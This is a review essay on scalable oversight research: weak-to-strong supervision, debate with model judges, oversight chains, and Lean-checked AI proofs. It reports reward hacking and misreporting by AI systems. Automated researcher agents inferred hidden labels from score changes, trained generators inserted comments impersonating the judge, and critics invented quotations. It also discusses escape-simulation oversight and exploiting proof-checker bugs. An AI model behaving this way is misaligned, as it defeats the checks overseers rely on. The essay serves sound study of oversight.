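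The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then learns the task and how much weight to give each supervisor at the same time. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without seeing any correct labels. RAVEN beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. It can help only if at least one supervisor is reasonably accurate. If all of them make the same mistake, the student's starting examples will include it.

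*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to sort individual labels instead of supervisors. A small network uses a model's internal activity to estimate which weak labels to trust. According to the paper, confidently wrong labels can completely disrupt a student model's learning when the data are unfamiliar.

Another approach is to have people label only questions they can answer reliably and hope that the student extends what it learns to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles. Models fine-tuned on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better or slightly worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

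### Training without a teacher

If a strong model can already do a task, it may do better without labels from a weak model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label its own training data. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. For example, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be labeled correct.

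This work includes one of the few comparisons with real human supervisors on a task where the model is much better than people. The task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five people got 60% right on a test sample. The model got 80% with the new method, the same as with correct labels. Labels from people did not bring out its full ability, but they covered only 48 examples and were 53.8% accurate, barely better than chance, so this was a hard test for weak supervision.

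The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Another Anthropic reward model scored it, on average, about as high as an assistant trained on the company's human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding.

A model can label its own data correctly only if it has information about what people want from it. In one test, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the model's labels were no more accurate than guessing because it had no information about this preference.

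It can also settle on the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several similar methods, and some that train on easy examples, under less favourable conditions. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy when the question mentioned that some character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. When the task was to identify which public statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident on contested political claims as on arithmetic.

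Canavan and colleagues point out that weak-to-strong supervision methods use similar confidence losses, though they did not test those methods. They found these failures because they had the correct labels. In real use, a model that had learned to predict political leaning instead of truth might look consistent and confident, and nobody would notice until it did serious damage.

### AI agents that look for better methods

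In April 2026, Anthropic reported much higher scores from methods that AI agents had developed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The student model had 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and the teacher had half a billion. Both models had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

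Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in another five days. They used 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

One of their better methods, with a PGR of 78%, combines the teacher's label with the student's initial prediction. Suppose the teacher labels A as correct and is right 60% of the time on questions like this one, but the student gives B an 80% chance. The odds in favour of A are (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.375, or a probability of about 27%, so the student trains mostly towards B. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from features such as its confidence, and repeats the process as the student improves.

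The results carried over only partly to other settings, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports:

| Setting | Best method | Second method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences, where the agents developed the methods | 97% | second-highest score |
| Checking mathematics | 94% | 75% |
| Checking code | 47% | worse than before |

Researchers could adjust settings for the new tasks but not the methods. Even the 47% was about twice what the best human-tuned method achieved. But on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's full training system, the method that weighs the two opinions improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues tested only one idea at this scale, and they suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would help.

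The 97% also depended on an answer key. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time, so they could keep whatever raised the score. That would be impossible on a task that nobody can mark. The result shows that much better methods exist for this pair of models, but not that anyone could have found them without the answers. The transfer to mathematics is more encouraging, since the agents had not developed the method on that task.

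Some agents exploited the scoring. One ignored the teacher altogether after noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Others changed a single prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, but caught and disqualified them. People could still follow what the agents had done, but Anthropic warns that they may not always be able to.

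*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a weaker AI system improving a stronger one at production scale. Claude Sonnet 5 designed further training for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that this closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 it released. Success was measured by benchmarks for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, rather than by Sonnet 5's own judgment. Chen and colleagues point out that such problems are safer to hand over than those where only a fallible human can tell whether a fix has worked.

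### How far a weak model resembles a person

Burns and colleagues identified two reasons their experiments might overstate how well human supervision would work. One is that people may be easier for a superhuman model to imitate than a small model is for a large one. Language models learn from human writing, so they get much more practice at predicting human mistakes than the mistakes of small language models. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors, but that trend might not hold with a human teacher. PGR was close to zero in the test where the student could simply repeat a hint, which is an extreme version of this problem.

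Human errors may also have simpler causes. People accepted more wrong answers after RLHF made those answers more convincing, and rhetoric shifted their verdicts on debates. If raters regularly prefer the more impressive of two answers, a student model can learn to choose the more impressive answer as easily as it could learn to reverse its answer on long questions.

The other difference is that training data already contain expert human work. A model that learns to answer science questions from a weak supervisor has probably read similar questions with good answers. A superhuman system's most important knowledge might not appear in any text, because no human has it, and it could be harder to bring out with a few labels.

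Burns and colleagues tested this with image models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The weak supervisor classified 56.6% of images correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. So a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen examples of the task in pretraining. But people can easily identify what is in a photograph, so the experiment still doesn't test knowledge that no human has.

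The experiments also leave out two dangers. Burns and colleagues assume that the pretrained model has no aims of its own that would lead it to deceive its supervisor. They also trained a reward model but did not use it to train an assistant. An assistant might learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so a PGR of 80% might overstate how useful that reward model would be.

In other respects, people may be better teachers than small models. They can look things up, discuss a difficult case and decline to answer when they don't know. They can also use debate or AI critics to improve their labels before a student model trains on them. Burns and colleagues regard such methods as complementary to their own.

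More experiments with real people would show which differences matter. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. Adults could also supervise them on questions outside their own field, such as those in GPQA. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a strong model on these people's answers and a second copy on answers with random errors at the same rate. If the first copy did much worse, human mistakes would be the kind that student models learn to imitate.

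## Experiments in which a weak model judges a stronger one

In weak-to-strong supervision, the weak model labels answers without help. In other experiments, researchers give the weak model the help they would offer a human judge, such as a debate or a critique, and measure how much its judgments improve.

Model judges make much larger experiments possible. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models. Most of these experiments use mathematics, code or logic puzzles, where a program can mark every answer exactly. Researchers can also train AI systems against a model judge. None of the trials with human judges included this kind of training. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a small training run of roughly 51,000 debates at about $250. Paying people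 to judge that many would cost far more.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large trial with nine tasks and about five million model calls. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. They also did better with debate than when they answered the question alone if the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. On the other tasks, debate improved little or not at all on answering alone.

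### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal published in May 2026, tests debate on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for it. The same model, now acting as a critic and free to agree, then assesses whether the solution is right and gives its reasons. A weaker model reads the exchange and accepts or rejects the solution. The comparison condition has no critic.

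Accuracy would be a misleading score here, because a judge that accepted everything would do well whenever most solutions were right. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. Each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", gets a score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "wrong", a hit is a wrong solution the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right solution it rejects, and a miss is a wrong solution it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate, but its F1 is 82% for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 41%. A judge that accepts 63 of the 70 right solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is 83% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 79%.

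Debate raised macro-F1 in three of the five model pairings. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself in the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed.

| Strong model / judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
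| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the two pairings without a significant gain, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judges also checked less after the critic gave its opinion, and tended to summarise that opinion instead. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they describe the condition as a minimum level of judge ability and also report gains in mathematics.

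Where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A critic could name an input on which a program failed, and the judge could work through that case. The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts and did not improve the score, so a developer who only wants a verdict can ask for a single critique.

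The judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1, so a developer could have gotten nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly. The reason to keep a separate judge is that the critic may be untrustworthy, especially if training rewards it for winning, though the critics in this experiment had no such training.

### Debates that left the judge no better off

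Carro and colleagues showed model judges the same kind of debates about unfamiliar science that made their human judges more accurate. Most of the models gained nothing:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
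| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The commercial models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little useful information, and a skilled debater always argued for the false side. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the critic could agree with a correct solution, which may explain much of the difference in results, though nobody has tested this directly.

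Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false general belief about the topic, to imitate a misinformed person. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These figures are weak evidence about people, because the instruction stayed in the prompt throughout, and a model that ignored the debate may have been following that instruction.

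Discussion among model judges helped only when the judges differed. In panels of seven copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels that mixed several models with different assigned personas, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58% to 64%.

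*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that competition between the models may be the problem with debate. It instead has two models that disagree look for the claim that causes their disagreement, and either may change its answer. On expert-level questions, weak judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the judge nearly always accepts an answer that both models agree on, so it rarely catches an error they share. The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, which an overseer would want to check.

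### Training against a judge

The debaters in all of these trials were existing models that followed instructions. Training models to win debates is a harder test, because it reinforces whatever wins, including tricks. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges became more accurate when debaters trained against copies of themselves. They first had to retrain the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, because it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was equally likely to argue for either answer.

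Google DeepMind ran a larger test in August 2026, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The test used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acted as both the generator, which solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the critic, which argued that each solution was wrong. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

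Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. One trick, inserting comments that impersonated the judge, appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

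Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so the critic closed 45% of the gap (the performance gap recovered, or PGR). The stability of training with a critic matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The comparison uses three runs without a critic, four with one, and only one with correct-answer rewards.

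The results also depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy then collapsed. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and told the judge that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this because the critic's job is to attack the generator's first answer as hard as it can, and users would see only that answer. But the word limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

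A separate experiment suggests that the judge was the bottleneck. The researchers froze the generator and used the correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A system can identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince a weaker judge that the answer is wrong.

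Extra debate helped more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The critic then bluffed, often inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the generator respond to the critique brought accuracy nearly back to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique.

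Wells and colleagues got a less reassuring result from a similar game, again with mathematics problems. The generator became more accurate, and when the judge was weak, it improved more with a critic than without one. But the judge got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the game, the critic first said that the solution looked right, then denounced it in the final message, when the generator could no longer reply.

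The generator could learn from such a judge because, in this kind of training, each solution's reward counts only in comparison with other solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, a right solution still earns more than average. Learning would stop only if the judge accepted right and wrong solutions equally often.

Kenton and colleagues think the two studies differ partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training. Wells and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence that debate helps, because they showed only one run of each type and put more effort into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. The judge hacking is harder to dismiss because it also appeared with a stronger judge, though more slowly.

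It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions and keeping the one the judge rated highest. This lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, but adding a critic removed the effect. Selecting the most successful critiques as well brought no significant further gain, though the test used only ten coding problems. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, using an untrained critic was no better than using none.

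### What determines how quickly a judge fails

A judge might fail because the system it judges is much more capable, or because it was a poor judge from the start. If the gap in ability is the main cause, the problem gets worse with each new generation of AI, whereas better judges could limit it if the judge's own quality matters more.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) compared the two explanations by training two small models on school arithmetic problems in 12 pairings with different judges. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the model. Judges accepted more answers as training went on in every pairing where Wang measured this, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. Against one of the weaker judges, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. So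 a system does not have to be more capable than its judge to fool it.

Many of the accepted answers were fluent and nearly right. The strongest judge in the main experiment accepted one in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end (a correlation of −0.69). The strongest judge ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. The gap in ability did not predict how soon judges were fooled. In one comparison, a judge 6.3 times the size of the model it judged was half fooled after about 26 training steps, while a judge 4.9 times the size of its model took about 90 steps to reach that point.

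These results favour the judge's own quality as the explanation, but 12 combinations were too few to separate its effect statistically from that of the gap. Wang also tested almost no judges weaker than the model they judged, the case that matters for superhuman AI. The smaller model made no clear progress even when Wang rewarded correct answers, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judges.

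### Chains of overseers

If a judge can supervise a somewhat stronger system, developers could build a chain in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win:

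overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. The overseer wins half the time at a gap of zero and 9% of the time at a gap of 400 points.

Engels and colleagues had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain another model. The overseer has to identify the killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find malicious behaviour hidden in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company. They gave each model a separate rating for each role and related these ratings to its general ability, measured by public votes on which chatbot gives better answers. A 400-point lead in general ability can correspond to a lead of more or less than 400 points in a particular game.

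For a system 400 points ahead in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% in the escape simulation. The debate figure can't be compared directly with the others, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. These estimates already assume the most favourable number of links in the chain.

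When each AI system oversees the next, stronger one, errors compound, because a bad system that gets past its overseer becomes the overseer of the next system. If oversight works 90% of the time at each of three steps, it works at all three 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the time. But dividing a large gap in ability into smaller ones makes oversight more likely to work at each step.

Suppose the final system is 600 points ahead of the first overseer, and each additional point of general ability adds one point of skill at the task. The table compares a single check with a chain of three checks, in which each system is 200 points ahead of its overseer.

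| | Single check | Each link of three | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task favours neither side | 3% | 24% | 1.4% |
| The task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage | 24% | 76% | 44% |

On a neutral task, the chain does worse than a single check. When the task favours the overseer, the chain nearly doubles the chance of success, and three links do slightly better than two or four would. Even then, oversight fails more often than it succeeds.

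Multiplying the links' chances of holding assumes that they fail independently. If three links each held 76% of the time, the chain would hold 76% of the time if they all failed in the same cases, but only 28% of the time if they always failed in different cases. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may depend on each other. They also told their models to act as adversaries, and a system that wanted to escape oversight might play differently.

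Greater general ability helped overseers more than their opponents in every game except the one with malicious code. In that game, more capable models were more likely to produce code that worked, but they were no better at hiding the malicious behaviour.

### Work without an answer key

Developers want model judges mainly for work that no program can grade, such as open-ended research or deciding whether code will be easy to maintain. A judge can recompute a disputed step in a math solution, but if a critic says that a research plan rests on a false assumption, the judge may have nothing to go by except how convincing the critic sounds. Kenton and colleagues expect sound arguments to be much harder to tell from merely persuasive ones in such cases.

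In one respect, their mathematics task may have been harder than this other work. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so a judge that noticed a mistake might have had to solve the problem itself. A serious flaw in a research plan, by contrast, is often reason enough to reject it.

The larger difficulty is knowing whether the supervision works. Kenton and colleagues could train without the correct answers, but they needed those answers to see that accuracy was falling while the reward rose. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to check that the critic beats the judge before relying on debate, and that check also requires known answers. Some failures are visible without an answer key, such as a critic winning nearly every case or a solution containing comments in the judge's name, but a wrong sum at the end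 of a fluent answer is much easier to miss.

Tricks for pleasing a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for correct answers lost more performance on new problems than the one rewarded for pleasing the judge. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few tasks where a judge is easy to fool could teach a model habits that it uses on many others.

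Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose studying tasks without answer keys by training small models and treating a much stronger model's verdicts as correct. This would expose tricks that the stronger model can detect, but not errors that both models share. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect future developers to use current AI systems to judge the next generation during training, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

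## A case: AI proofs that computers can check and few people can read

A confident tone or an invented quotation can sway a human or model judge, but it has no effect on a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. In autumn 2026, mathematicians used such programs to check AI proofs that hardly anyone can read, including a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### October and November 2026

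On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by its AI. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI said the papers covered 372 open problems, completely solving 63% of them and solving special cases of another 27%. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result reportedly took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

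About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives this figure in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the code prevents mistakes, because three papers picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time.

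On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge guided the early work, but he wrote in the announcement that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

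Alpöge published no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean code. He first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but admitted a few days later that this was a joke. Landymore (2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge has not released those pages, so nobody else can count them, and the code is a better guide to the proof's size. At ten seconds per line, someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 24 years to read the code.

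Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed that the proof was correct, though nobody could read it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. People could read Masullo's proof, but about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

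### How a program can replace a reader

In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls a definition of proof that the mathematician David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies the new statement". Checking such a list takes no insight because the checker only has to compare each entry with earlier ones, so a longer proof takes more time to check but no more intelligence.

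Lean is based on a richer logic, but the principle is the same. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives the example of a theorem that if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, then *a* ≤ *c* + 1. The proof first shows that *a* ≤ *c*, then uses the fact that anything at most *c* is also at most *c* + 1. The user writes each step as a short command. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. If the last step had concluded that *a* ≤ *c* − 1, the kernel would have rejected the proof because no rule allows that step.

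The kernel never receives the commands, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Even if the author is careless or dishonest, a correct kernel will accept only valid proofs. People therefore have to trust one small program instead of the AI system.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a given statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what people think it means. Lean will accept a statement as well formed before anyone has proved it, and even if it is false.

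### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

Buzzard's post, from 12 November, sets out what someone should ask before accepting that an AI-written proof is correct because Lean has checked it:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that compiles and looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could complete a proof of the statement.

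A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. Suppose someone tries to exclude zero but types *a* < 0 instead of *a* > 0. No natural number is below zero, so the statement now applies to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. A careless reader might think that Lean had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such mistakes when the statement is short. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted them. Mathlib's human contributors also review each other's work. But the Hodge conjecture needs definitions that Mathlib does not have yet. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed statement of it relied on more than 10,000 additional lines.

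The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the statement would be false and no proof would exist. However, a definition that was too broad would not make the statement false, so the proof does not rule out that kind of error.

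For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that a computer had confirmed the conjecture.

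Even when the statements match, the Lean proof may use a different argument from the written proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a difference in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but a mathematician who studies the written proof is learning an argument that no computer has checked.

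**Compiling the code.** *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. In 2024, Buzzard had started a multi-year project to do the same. Anthropic asked him to look at the result. He put its length at 13 million lines, while *Calabi-Yau at 50* gives about 14 million. Because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, he ran it in isolation from the rest of his computer. It quickly ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled.

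The check was sound, but it depended on hardware from the company whose work Buzzard was checking. The Riemann proof did not have this problem. Dozens of people reported within a day that they had compiled it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Code can compile and still prove something other than the statement it displays. For example, it could define the zeta function to equal 1 everywhere. That function has no zeros, so the "Riemann hypothesis" for it would be trivially true. The code could also assume the theorem as an extra axiom.

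To rule out such a switch, volunteers wrote the statement alone in a separate file that drew only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

**Bugs in Lean.** A soundness bug is an error in the kernel that lets it accept a proof of something false. One such bug can let someone "prove" any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. Buzzard notes that Lean has had a soundness bug and could well have more. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers within a short time. Some feared that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics.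 Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Using several checkers would not help if Lean's logic itself were flawed, so Breitner built a checker called con-leche that comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof takes set theory for granted.

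The Riemann proof passed Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, including con-leche, which took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a machine running 64 tasks at once. Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche because the one supplied with Lean could not handle one type of definition in the proof and had not produced a result.

Much of the October release has had less scrutiny. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had systematically run these tests on many of OpenAI's papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

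### How AI proofs differ from human ones

These proofs are hard to read partly because they are long, but also for other reasons. *Compression is all you need* (2026) argues that human mathematics is the part of mathematics that people can compress by building definitions, lemmas and theorems on top of one another. A lemma is a smaller result that a mathematician proves once and then cites wherever she needs it.

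Aryal measured how well proofs use this kind of compression, comparing Mathlib with 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library. Suppose a proof needs the same 20-step argument in five places. Writing it out each time takes 100 steps, while proving it once and citing it five times takes 25, a possible saving of 75 steps. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, which would shorten this example to about 77 steps, while Mathlib's achieved 73%, which would shorten it to about 45.

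Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, compared four AI-written libraries with Mathlib and two other libraries whose contributions people review.

| | Human | AI | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible compression achieved | 73% | 31% | Aryal |
| The same, for proofs without automated search | 86% | 55% | Aryal |
| Proofs that get shorter without their intermediate claims | 13% | 40% | Aryal |
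| Median length of a proof, in words and symbols | 10–17 | 22–49 | Asher and Pellegrino |
| Intermediate claims per theorem | 0.2–0.6 | 0.8–3.2 | Asher and Pellegrino |
| Results and definitions that other files cannot use | 1–4% | 14–37% | Asher and Pellegrino |

A December 2026 study found a much larger difference in length, according to Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site. The study measured "compression debt", meaning how much of a proof its author wrote out in full instead of splitting it into named lemmas that others can use. It compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with all of Mathlib. The AI proofs were about twenty times as long as human proofs of statements of similar length. The gap may be wider than in Asher and Pellegrino's data because their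 medians include every small result in a library, and most of those have short proofs.

The study also found that both people and AI agents were less likely to build on theorems with more compression debt. Later maintenance does not solve the problem, since it shortened human proofs by only a few per cent over several years.

Part of the difference has little to do with AI. Mathlib's contributors also keep a separate archive of one-off proofs, which has 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, within the range for AI libraries. An author settling a single question has less reason to write reusable lemmas than one building a library. Contributors have also tidied Mathlib for years. Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they use more automation, meaning commands that make Lean search for the steps itself. Apart from that, they were no more compressible than Mathlib's.

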